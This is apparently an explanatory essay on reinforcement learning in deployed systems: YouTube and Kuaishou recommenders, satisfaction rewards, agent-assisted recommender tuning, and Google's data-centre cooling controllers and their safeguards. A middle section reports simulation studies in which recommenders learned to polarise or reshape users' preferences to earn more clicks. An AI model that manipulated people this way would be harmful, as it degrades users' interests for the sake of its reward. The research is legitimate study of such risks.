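| Sample nominations at random from the policy | The same model, always nominating its likeliest videos | No significant change | Not reported |
| Use exploration data in training as well | A model with equal data but no exploration | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Add the off-policy correction | Training weighted only by reward | No significant change | +0.53% |
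| Add the top-K correction, with K at 16 | The ordinary off-policy correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raise the cap on weights from e³ to e⁵, about 148 | The production system, with the cap at e³ | −0.52% | Not reported |

To explore, the system nominated some of the videos it rated most probable and sampled the rest from a larger set of good matches, because sampling from YouTube's whole collection would have shown viewers some inappropriate videos. To test whether the resulting data improved learning, the team split users into groups of 90, 5 and 5 per cent. The first two groups got nominations without randomness, and the third got nominations that included sampled videos. One model learned from the first and second groups and another from the first and third, so both had the same amount of data. Only 5 per cent of users supplied the exploration data, which may be why the gain was so small.

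The off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most popular videos, as the simulation would suggest. People also watched more videos in the same total time. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more, but the inference is weak, since people were also spending less time on each video. When the top-K correction later raised view time and slightly lowered the number of videos viewed, the team counted that as an improvement too.

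The team tested the top-K correction by changing K from its production setting of 16. Setting K to 1, which removes the correction, reduced view time by 0.66 per cent. Setting it to 2 caused a smaller drop, and 32 matched production. In a follow-up test, 8 beat production by 0.15 per cent. The correction clearly increased view time, though 16 wasn't quite the best setting.

We can't add these results together because each test compared a change with the production system at the time, which already included earlier changes and supplied the training data. The team looked at other metrics but published only view time and videos viewed, so there is no public record of the guardrail metrics.

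Even a gain of a fraction of a per cent matters a lot on a platform as large as YouTube. *KuaiFormer* (2024), a paper from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, treats about 0.1 per cent more watch time as a satisfactory gain. Its new neural network for shortlisting videos raised watch time by 0.126 to 0.411 per cent in three parts of the app, and this was among the company's most significant retrieval experiments that year. By that standard the top-K correction was a big success, but it was a one-off engineering improvement and did not transform the product.

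In a talk in February 2019, Minmin Chen said that the reinforcement-learning system was YouTube's most successful launch in two years and had raised sitewide views by nearly 1 per cent. When The New York Times played a recording of the talk to a YouTube spokesman, he confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but disputed that the launch was the most successful. He said the system was meant to make recommendations more accurate by offsetting a bias towards popular content. The published tests support that description of the off-policy correction, but they don't show how the launch compared with others.

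### A horizon of hours

The published design credits a recommendation only with rewards that arrive within 4 to 10 hours, a much shorter period than the newspaper suggested when it also called the system "a kind of long-term addiction machine". A video can get credit for an evening of viewing, but not for bringing the viewer back the next week, and it isn't penalised if the viewer gives up YouTube the next month.

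The learner also did not control YouTube in real time. Chen and colleagues say technical constraints ruled this out. It learned from logs up to a day old, and the ranking model made the final selection from its nominations and those of the other candidate generators. The system still meets the three conditions for a useful case, though its choices shaped only some of its later data. These tests didn't measure whether it also changed what viewers wanted.

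### SlateQ

Other Google researchers tried a longer horizon in the ranking stage. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, call a set of videos shown together a slate, and their method SlateQ. It is a form of Q-learning, which would ordinarily need a value for every possible slate. With only twenty videos and three places there are already 1,140 slates, ignoring order. SlateQ needs a value only for each video:

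Q(s, A) = Σ P(i|s, A) · Q(s, i)

Here A is the slate, P(i|s, A) is the probability that the viewer picks video i from it, and Q(s, i) is the expected engagement from then on if they do. Suppose a viewer has a 30 per cent chance of picking one video, after which they watch for 20 minutes in total, and a 10 per cent chance of picking another, after which they watch for 60. Each video contributes 6 minutes, so the slate is worth 12. The formula works if viewers pick at most one video per slate and what happens next depends only on that video.

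In a simulation of 5,000 users, the version of SlateQ that later went live produced 5.8 per cent more engagement than random recommendations, while a system that optimized only for immediate engagement produced 4.5 per cent more. In a separate comparison, a learner that treated each slate as a single action did worse than SlateQ and took about six times as long to train.

The live test ran for three weeks on YouTube's homepage with a small fraction of users. The existing ranking model combined several predictions, including one of immediate engagement. Ie and colleagues replaced that prediction with an estimate of engagement over several visits within a fixed, undisclosed number of days. They discounted later engagement by the time between visits, so engagement tomorrow counted more than the same engagement next week.

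Engagement was higher throughout the test, and the difference was statistically significant. But the paper shows the size of the gain only in a graph, so it can't be compared exactly with Chen and colleagues' 0.85 per cent. The comparison between the two ranking models is still persuasive because they had the same network structure and inputs. The test also used a weaker version of SlateQ, which estimated the value of continuing with the existing policy after each choice. This gives one step of improvement, whereas full Q-learning estimates the value of the best later choices.

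### Asking viewers whether they were satisfied

A longer horizon doesn't help if the reward measures the wrong thing. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, analysed more than two million survey responses from a large recommendation platform. People who had watched or read the same proportion of an item often rated it very differently. An earlier version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, appeared at a 2021 workshop.

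Survey responses are too rare to use directly as a reward. Only about 2 per cent of people answer surveys, and roughly one engagement signal in thousands comes with a response. So the team trained a network to predict whether each viewer would have rated an item satisfying, meaning four or five stars out of five. They then multiplied the engagement reward by the predicted probability, or set the reward to zero if the probability was below 0.75. This reduced or removed the reward for items that held viewers' attention but were unlikely to satisfy them.

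The team put this reward into a REINFORCE candidate generator and ran an A/B test for over a month. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23 per cent and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 per cent. Both measures partly depend on another model's predictions of survey answers, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. Dislikes also fell by 1.11 per cent and dismissals by 3.03 per cent, though neither was used in the reward or in training the prediction network. The new reward seems closer to what people wanted, but it is still a proxy based on the small group of people who answer surveys.

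YouTube later used a similar measure of satisfaction as the main objective of its ranking stage. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network, with about ten thousand parameters, that replaced a hand-designed formula for combining predictions. YouTube launched it first on the page where people watch videos, then on the homepage and in Shorts, its short-video feed. The network learns from about 1 per cent of traffic, mostly so that the team can train many versions side by side, each on data from its own rankings. The first version improved long-term satisfaction by 0.21 per cent, and a better model of how people scan a list added 0.66 per cent.

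The network scores a video by its lift, which is the future satisfaction expected if the viewer clicks it minus the satisfaction expected if they leave the page without clicking. The second amount isn't zero, because someone who leaves may well find another video through the homepage. When the team set it to zero to test whether it mattered, the satisfaction credited to the watch page's own recommendations rose by 0.2 per cent, but the measure for YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46 per cent. This is an unusually clean measurement of a local proxy working against the real objective, since the watch page's metric rose by counting viewing that would have happened anyway.

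Wu and colleagues also train the network to keep secondary objectives above set levels, which act much like guardrail metrics during training. A change to the model's structure shifted one secondary objective by 13.15 per cent with fixed weights and by 1.46 per cent with the new method.

Exploration also needed different tests. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no effect on engagement, or even a negative one. A likely reason is that both groups of users share the same collection of videos. If exploration helps a new video find its audience, the control group benefits too, so the test measures only the engagement lost to exploration. Su and colleagues designed experiments that measure how exploration affects the collection, then related the collection's growth to users' long-term experience.

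### Kuaishou and the next visit

Kuaishou made the viewer's return part of its recommender's reward. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns to shorten the time between sessions.

The policy chooses videos indirectly, by setting the weights in a fixed formula. Other models predict eight kinds of response to each candidate video, such as long views, likes and comments. At each request, the policy gives each kind of response a weight between 0 and 4. For example, it might put a high weight on follows for a viewer who seems likely to return for videos by familiar creators. The formula multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results, and the viewer sees the six videos with the highest totals.

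The delayed reward is higher when the next session starts sooner. The discount factor is 0.95 per session, with no discounting within a session, so the gap twenty sessions from now still counts about 36 per cent as much as the next one. This horizon is far longer than the one in Chen and colleagues' system, but Kuaishou's policy also has far less freedom.

Return times are a difficult reward to learn from because people come back, or stay away, for reasons unrelated to the recommendations. The algorithm therefore compares each actual return time with a predicted one. Heavy users return quickly whatever they see, so Kuaishou trains a separate policy for them. A user may return hours or days later, after the policy has changed, so the algorithm is designed to rely less on past choices that differ from those the current policy would make. The training objective also rewards immediate watch time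 and interactions, with the same weight as retention.

In the live test, Kuaishou randomly assigned users to either this system or a standard method of searching for good weights. After 100 days, users of the new system opened the app 0.45 per cent more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2 per cent higher. Retention, the share of users who came back, was up 0.053 per cent after one day and 0.063 per cent after seven. Cai and colleagues say that changes of 0.1 per cent in daily users and 0.01 per cent in retention are statistically significant at this scale, and Kuaishou launched the system fully.

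The gains grew slowly until day 80 and then sharply until day 100, and the paper doesn't explain why. A two-week test like MSN's would have ended before the sharpest growth. Cai and colleagues treat retention as a reflection of satisfaction, but people can also open an app more often out of habit or boredom, so more visits don't necessarily mean more satisfaction.

### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

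Recent public accounts still describe reinforcement learning as one part of a larger recommender. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that production systems across several industries restrict it to a narrow part of the decision and keep the existing ranker, controller or optimiser around it. In recommenders, reinforcement learning may nominate videos, as at YouTube, or set the weights in a ranking formula, as at Kuaishou. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most deployed rankers, including those at Meta and Pinterest, still used a hand-designed formula to combine predictions and searched for good weights. There is no public count of large recommenders that use reinforcement learning.

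Much of the recent research is about rewards that arrive late or rarely. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) uses early signals as imperfect clues to a long-term outcome, so the system can start learning before that outcome is known. For survey answers, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes methods that break satisfaction into smaller, more frequent rewards. Both approaches speed up learning, but each adds another proxy that could reward the wrong thing.

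People still decide what these systems are for. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. It describes a multi-stage recommender in which business goals determine the weights. Total engagement is the platform's central metric because its revenue depends on how much people use the app.

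Engineers also improve a recommender through a slow process of testing changes and keeping the ones that perform best. Some companies have recently given part of that work to agents built on language models. In *AutoLR* (2026), agents use records of earlier experiments to propose and test changes to a recommender, while people control live A/B tests and full launches. The system completed 1,586 distinct evaluations across two recommendation settings, and nine production records describe how changes that engineers selected performed online.

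*AutoLR* also reports a fault in this loop. When a change appears to beat the current best version, it becomes the baseline for the next round. But some changes only look better by chance, and after enough rounds the records can show steady progress that nobody can reproduce. An agent that runs more experiments has more opportunities to accept such changes, so the fault could get worse as the work gets faster.

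*RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a similar system that limits agents to fixed decision points. Three business teams used it over 78 days. In one business, the paper reports improvements ranging from 10 to 45 per cent across user groups, far above the fractions of a per cent in the YouTube and Kuaishou tests. It gives no confidence intervals for these figures and does not correct for multiple comparisons, and the evidence from another business is a single session. These results are too uncertain to show that agents improve recommenders faster than engineers do.

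## Whether recommenders learned to change their users

Watch time can rise because a recommender gets better at finding videos that people like. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that it can also rise because the recommender changes what people like. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book about aligning AI systems with human values, he considers an algorithm that maximises the chance of a click. He says the real solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than the obvious strategy of showing people things they like to click on. Murray reproduces the passage in *Algorithms That Change Us*.

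Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm could gain by making moderates extreme. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes this part of the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks for evidence. Russell says these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", but they could learn to make users more extreme by trial and error, without understanding politics.

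Russell claims that a recommender system can learn to change its users because changing them increases its reward. This is often confused with two weaker claims, that engagement may be a poor measure of what people want and that ranking may fill their feeds with angrier or more partisan material than they would otherwise see. Both weaker claims could be true of a system that never changed anyone's tastes, or that changed them by accident.

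Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering precisely. They compare the policies the same system would learn in two worlds, the real one and one where recommendations have no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the real system exploits user tampering. A system that shows outrage only because outrage gets clicks today would do so in both worlds, so it would not count. The definition is a little too broad, since it would also include a system that changed people by accident and then adapted to their new tastes.

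### What the mechanism needs

A recommender gains from changing a user only if its horizon is long enough for the extra clicks to make up for any lost during the change. Suppose a reader clicks 10 per cent of headlines. Showing this reader partisan headlines for a month would lower the rate to 8 per cent during that month, then raise it to 13 per cent from then on. The system would lose 2 clicks per hundred headlines for 30 days and then gain 3 per hundred, so it would break even after another 20 days. A learner credited with less than 50 days of clicks would get more of them by avoiding the partisan headlines.

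YouTube's published horizon of 4 to 10 hours is far too short for a plan like this. Kuaishou's was much longer, but its results on visits don't show whether people's tastes changed. If partisan headlines got more clicks immediately, even a system that didn't plan ahead would show them, and any change in the reader would be a side effect.

The learner also needs data that show the effect. If the old policy picked a partisan headline at random one time in ten, the probability that any given ten picks in a row were all partisan would be one in ten billion. A gradual effect might show up in shorter runs, but the learner would still have to separate a small drift over weeks from news events, holidays and everything else that affects clicking. Its information about each user must also contain some trace of the drift, or the learner can't detect when to start exploiting it.

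Finally, recommendations have to change people in ways that earn more reward. Whether they do depends on how people respond, and more training can't create the effect.

Most of the rankers that outsiders have audited were supervised predictors, not reinforcement learners. Training a predictor for accuracy could still favor changing users, because making them more predictable would make the predictor more accurate.

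### Simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a system's own actions change the people or data it encounters. The change can be good, as when a collision alarm reduces collisions. Krueger and colleagues worried about learners that raise their scores by causing shifts their designers never intended, and built small "unit tests" to detect such learners.

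In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and plays each round against its own previous choice. Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 per round, and always defecting averages −0.5. But the discount factor is set to 0, so the agent gets no credit for the next round and ought to defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to pursue the long-run benefit anyway. In another test, a supervised predictor has a similar incentive, because getting one number wrong can make a different number easier to predict next time.

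Ordinary learners almost always passed. The team then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, although each still trained only on its immediate results. A learner that cooperates tends to score higher when the outer loop compares the population, so the outer loop copies it.

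Q-learning could fail even without an outer loop. With a discount factor of 0, it still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeats its last action, it mostly observes the payoffs for cooperating twice in a row, which is 0, and for defecting twice in a row, which is −0.5. This can make cooperating look as good as defecting, so setting a short horizon is weaker protection than it appears.

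Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where a small neural network predicts which type of article each user will click and puts that type at the top. The simulated users are designed to become more interested in any topic they see at the top, and to visit more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. The audience therefore shifts under any training method. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed the mix of users faster and changed their interests more. At any given accuracy above 60 per cent, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training.

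The "human-driven RL" that Gilbert and colleagues describe resembles a slow version of this outer loop. If engineers keep whichever recommender has the best retention, they can end up choosing one that makes its test users more loyal or predictable, even if it is only a supervised predictor. The analogy is loose, because people choose what to launch for many reasons, whereas the simulated outer loop selected learners automatically every few steps.

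The team's remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so a learner that changes one audience is moved before it can benefit. This brought the learners' behaviour close to normal in the unit tests but didn't work well on the simulated news site.

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their Q-learning system a long horizon from the start. It makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for each click. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first. A "strong left" user starts by clicking 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. The crucial assumption is that each article from the opposing side raises, on average, a partisan user's click rate for their own side, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. This assumption draws on research in which exposure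 to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, though Kasirzadeh and Evans stress that they simplified it heavily.

If the factor is always 1.1, seven right-wing articles are enough to bring the left-wing user to the ceiling. A system that showed only left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks. One that showed seven right-wing articles first would get an average of 0.7 clicks from those and 17.25 from the other 23, about 18 in total.

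The trained system found a strategy of this kind. It spent most of the first quarter testing left-wing users with centrist and left-wing articles, then showed them mainly right-wing ones. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and followed the same pattern with types of user absent from its training. The simulation gave it no way to polarise centrists, and it mostly showed them centrist articles.

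A crude baseline earned similar rewards by recommending the first ten articles at random and then sticking with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative policy when a less manipulative one did about as well. But the comparison is imperfect because the baseline polarised people too, since about a third of its random articles came from the side opposing any partisan user.

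Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a reinforcement learner with a myopic recommender, which ignores future engagement. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. The team also made users' choices less random in two regions of the space of possible preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. Both recommenders drew users towards one of these regions, but the reinforcement learner did so much more strongly.

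The team scored each recommender in three ways, with higher numbers meaning that the recommendations suited the stated preferences better.

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

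Ordinary reinforcement learning scored highest on the top row, which corresponds to an engagement metric, but its recommendations were worth nothing by the standards users started with. The version with a penalty, which was also trained to do well on the lower two rows, avoided most of the shift but got about 30 per cent less engagement.

These scores relied on full knowledge of how the simulated users changed. A company would have to estimate how its users change, so the team trained a model on logs of users' choices and used it to simulate their future preferences. A penalised policy trained against this model still did far better on the combined scores than an unpenalised one. The method might therefore work on real logs, but it needs a good account of how preferences lead to choices. It also uses random recommendations as the standard for how tastes would develop naturally, which is a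 strange choice.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate. All three teams wrote the crucial effect into their simulated users by hand. Their results are good evidence that standard training methods can find and use such an effect when it exists, but they don't show whether real people respond this way or how strongly.

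### Audits of YouTube and Twitter

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested YouTube with bots that copied real people. They took sequences of 120 videos from the records of American desktop users. Four bots watched the first 60 videos in a sequence, so YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then continued with the videos the real person had watched. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations. One picked the top sidebar video each time, one picked a random sidebar video, and one picked a random homepage video.

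The team repeated this for 125 viewing histories. Of these, 93 came from a group with largely far-right news diets, though that group made up only about 1 per cent of the full set of histories. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content, and it showed no clear trend over the remaining 60 videos. People who had just watched several far-right videos in quick succession tended to watch more of them, but bots with the same history that followed recommendations watched content that was less partisan.

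In another experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to a centrist's viewing history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

This result counts against the popular idea that YouTube leads ordinary viewers step by step into extremism. The result applies only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and claimed to have cut the watch time of "borderline" and harmful content by 50 to 70 per cent. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and the recommender may respond differently to viewing at normal speed.

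The study is weaker as evidence about Russell's claim. A bot has no opinions to change, and the real people's tastes in 2021 and 2022 may already have reflected years of recommendations. Moderate recommendations don't rule out tampering either, since the manipulative policy in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation showed left-wing users right-wing articles. But that policy went through distinct phases, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no such pattern. Because their audit covers YouTube's whole recommender, it also can't isolate the effect of the candidate generator trained by reinforcement learning.

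Twitter's ranker was a more typical supervised system. In April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each person they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. They asked the person about all the posts in random order.

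The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations. When asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one, people rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political posts lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so it raised the metric while choosing political posts that people wanted less.

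Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's feed by that person's own ratings of the posts. Anger and hostility fell, but hostility fell mainly because the feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and posts from the other side became rarer. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore make feeds more one-sided, although the team had only about twenty posts per person to choose from.

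The study measured reactions to individual posts, and those may fade. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023), which found no significant effect of ranking on users' hostility towards political opponents over periods of up to three months. But an experiment that changes only some users' feeds can miss changes in what people post. If angry posts get more attention, people may write more of them, and users with a chronological feed will see those too.

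Good evidence shows that ranking by engagement changes what people see, and some evidence suggests that it serves their stated wishes poorly, at least for political posts on Twitter. Simulations support the further claim that a system could learn to alter people because doing so raised engagement, but the audits do not show that any system did. Twitter's ranker could not have learned such a strategy directly, because its training scored only its predictions, though choosing among versions in A/B tests could still have favoured it indirectly.

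To test this properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to either a long-horizon policy or one trained to ignore its effects on users' later preferences, and measure their tastes over several months. Outsiders can't do this without the platform's help.

### When users learned to ignore ads

Google measured lasting changes in its users, though these came from the users' own learning. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied "ads blindness", in which people who see poor ads become less likely to click on ads in general. The opposite effect is "ads sightedness", in which good ads make people more willing to click.

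A short A/B test can easily miss a slow change in users. Suppose that showing more ads immediately raises clicks by 10 per cent, but gradually makes people 12 per cent less willing to click. Clicks eventually settle at 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of their original level, a loss of about 3 per cent. If the decline in willingness follows an exponential curve with a time constant of 60 days, only about a fifth of it will have happened after two weeks. A test ending then would show a gain of roughly 7 per cent, so a system that optimised the two-week figure would keep adding ads.

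Running the test for longer wasn't enough, because seasonal changes and updates to other parts of the system could hide a small shift in users' behaviour. The team therefore added a period after each test in which both groups saw the same ads. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what they had experienced during the test.

This revealed the effect only after the test ended, often after several months. To follow the effect as it happened, the team also gave the new version to a different random set of users every day. These users saw the same ads as the long-term test group but had spent nearly all their time with the old version. Each day, the gap between the two groups measured how much the long-term group had learned. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

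Reshuffling users daily has much the same effect as context swapping. A version assigned new users every day gets no credit for changing them, whereas a version that keeps the same users for months does. Google compared the two to detect harm that its normal tests missed, and the same comparison could help detect whether a recommender benefits from changing its users.

Google then changed what it optimised. The team used the long studies to build models that predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main drivers of these effects were the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by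 about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

These are Google employees' accounts of their own work, and each long-term study supplied only one data point for the models. But the cut in mobile ads would be hard to explain if Google hadn't believed its measurements. The new metric corrected for ads blindness, in which people learn to ignore ads, by counting later behaviour. A system would also need to count later behaviour to profit from changing people. In search advertising, doing so favoured better ads, because people who had learned to ignore ads were worth less to Google.

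## Cooling control at Google's data centers

Cooling is a simpler setting for reinforcement learning than a video feed because there are no viewers whose tastes the system could change. The metric is energy use, which sensors record every few minutes, and operators nearly always want less of it. But the easiest way to save cooling energy is to let the servers overheat, so engineers also have to set limits, and much of the trouble in these projects came from those limits.

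In a large data center, servers heat the air, and air handling units cool it by blowing it across coils of cold water. The warmed water returns to a central plant, where cooling towers shed its heat by evaporation. When the outside air is too warm or humid for the towers to cool the water enough, chillers, which work like refrigerators, cool it further. Each machine has setpoints, such as the target temperature of the water leaving a chiller. Running the towers harder uses more electricity but lets the chillers use less, and the best balance shifts with the weather and the load. Conventional controllers set this balance with fixed rules.

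### From recommendations to control

Google's first machine-learning tool for cooling only made predictions. Joe Kava, Google's data-center chief, said in Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency* that people still had to make the judgements: "I still want our engineers to review the recommendations."

By 2016 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had joined the work. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how they trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. Operators vetted the recommendations and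 carried them out.

Evans and Gao report a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy at a live data center, which they equate with a 15 per cent cut in PUE overhead, the energy used for everything except computing. If the computers use 100 units of energy and everything else uses 12, the PUE is 1.12. A 15 per cent cut in overhead would then lower the 12 to 10.2 and the building's total from 112 to 110.2, a reduction of 1.6 per cent. That would still be a lot of electricity for a company of Google's size, but far less than a reader might expect from the 40 per cent figure.

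The published evidence is a graph of one typical test day. PUE drops when the team turns the recommendations on and rises again when it turns them off, so the weather is an unlikely explanation. But Evans and Gao don't say how many days they tested. They promised a publication on the method, and two years later Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind take 2 AI to control Googles data center cooling* (2018) noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished.

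This system barely counted as reinforcement learning, because its networks learned to make accurate forecasts, like the news site's click predictor, and people decided how to use the forecasts.

The software had taught the operators useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but following its advice took too much effort, so they asked for more automation. In 2018 Google announced that its software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centers. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a five-minute cycle. The software takes a snapshot from the sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use, and picks the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits. The data center's own control system then checks the settings before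 applying them.

The 2018 system was much closer to reinforcement learning. Its networks still made predictions, but the software acted on them without waiting for a person, and the results became data for later training.

At launch the system used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline, and after nine months it used about 30 per cent less. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. However, they compared the system with historical performance rather than with randomly chosen days under the old rules, so seasonal changes, or improvements engineers may have made to the software or equipment, could explain part of the gain. The 30 per cent figure can't be compared with the 40 per cent figure from 2016 because they use different measures.

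Some of the software's choices surprised the operators. One operator said it had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that during a tornado watch in the Midwest, the software chose settings that operators found counterintuitive but that turned out, on closer scrutiny, to be the right ones for saving energy.

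### Eight safeguards and a narrow range

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

1. Continuous monitoring for violations of the safety limits.
2. Automatic failover to a neutral state if the software violates a limit.
3. Smooth transfer during a failover, to prevent sudden changes to the plant.
4. Two checks on every action, one against limits that the operators set and another by the local control system against its own limits.
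5. Constant communication between the software, which runs in the cloud, and the plant.
6. Uncertainty estimates, which rule out actions when the networks' confidence is low.
7. Conventional rules as a backup if the software has to give up control.
8. Human override, which is always available and takes precedence over the software.

Only the uncertainty estimates depend on the quality of the networks. The other safeguards would work in much the same way around any controller.

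Google also deliberately restricted the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some savings for safety and reliability, and they expected to widen the range as the technology matured. Unlike this restriction on what the software could do, the staged launches at Yahoo and Microsoft limited how many people a new policy reached.

### Three hours of random settings

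Another Google team worked on cooling the server floor, where dozens of air handling units each have a fan and a water valve. Each unit had its own simple controller, which adjusted the unit to bring nearby readings closer to a target. Because the controllers worked independently, some units could end up doing little while others ran at full capacity.

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes software that controlled all the cooling units together. The software started with a model that predicted no change whatever the settings were. For three hours it changed every fan and valve setting by small random amounts, within a range that past data suggested was safe. It used the results to learn a linear model, which predicted the next temperatures and pressures as weighted sums of readings and settings from the previous two and a half minutes.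 For each spot, the model included only the effects of nearby equipment.

The software then used the model to plan a sequence of settings every 30 seconds. It chose the sequence with the lowest predicted penalty, which combined squared deviations from the target temperatures and pressures with a term for fan and water use. It carried out only the first step, then took new readings and planned again. Unlike the recommenders at YouTube and Kuaishou, this controller compares possible futures before it acts, but it predicts only the air and water conditions on one floor.

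Random exploration produced a better model than a much larger log of normal operation. The team trained a second model on a week of data from the old controllers, 56 times as much as the first model had, and a third on three hours of data collected by always using the settings that looked best so far. Each model then controlled the floor's cooling for about a day. Under comparable temperatures and pressures, the average cost was 110 for the model trained on random exploration, 118 for the one trained on the week of old data, and 140 for the one trained without exploration. The old controllers kept conditions so steady that their data contained little information about what the settings did.

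The new controller cut costs by 6 per cent compared with the old ones when it pursued the same kind of temperature target, and by about 9 per cent when it directly controlled the temperature in front of the servers. These comparisons used about a day of data from the new system and a week from the old one, and the old controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. Lazic and colleagues therefore describe 9 per cent as a potential saving and say a precise figure would need longer experiments.

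"Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control" calls its method model-based reinforcement learning. The term reasonably describes how the software learned, which was by experimenting on the cooling system it would later control. The software chose settings with model-predictive control, a standard technique from control engineering, and the people who wrote its cost function had already decided how to trade energy use against temperature.

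### How the algorithm chooses a setting

The fullest public account of the data-center algorithm is in a paper about cooling other kinds of buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one Gamble and Gao described, but they changed it to handle more machines and less predictable demand for cooling.

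The software receives 50 sensor readings and chooses 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of cooling towers to run. Its reward is the energy the plant uses, with a minus sign. Every five minutes it goes through four steps:

1. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy every fixed limit on the settings themselves. Most are close to the current settings, and a few are further away.
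2. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. They also predict the highest or lowest value that each restricted sensor will reach. The ten networks start from different random weights, so their disagreement is a measure of uncertainty.
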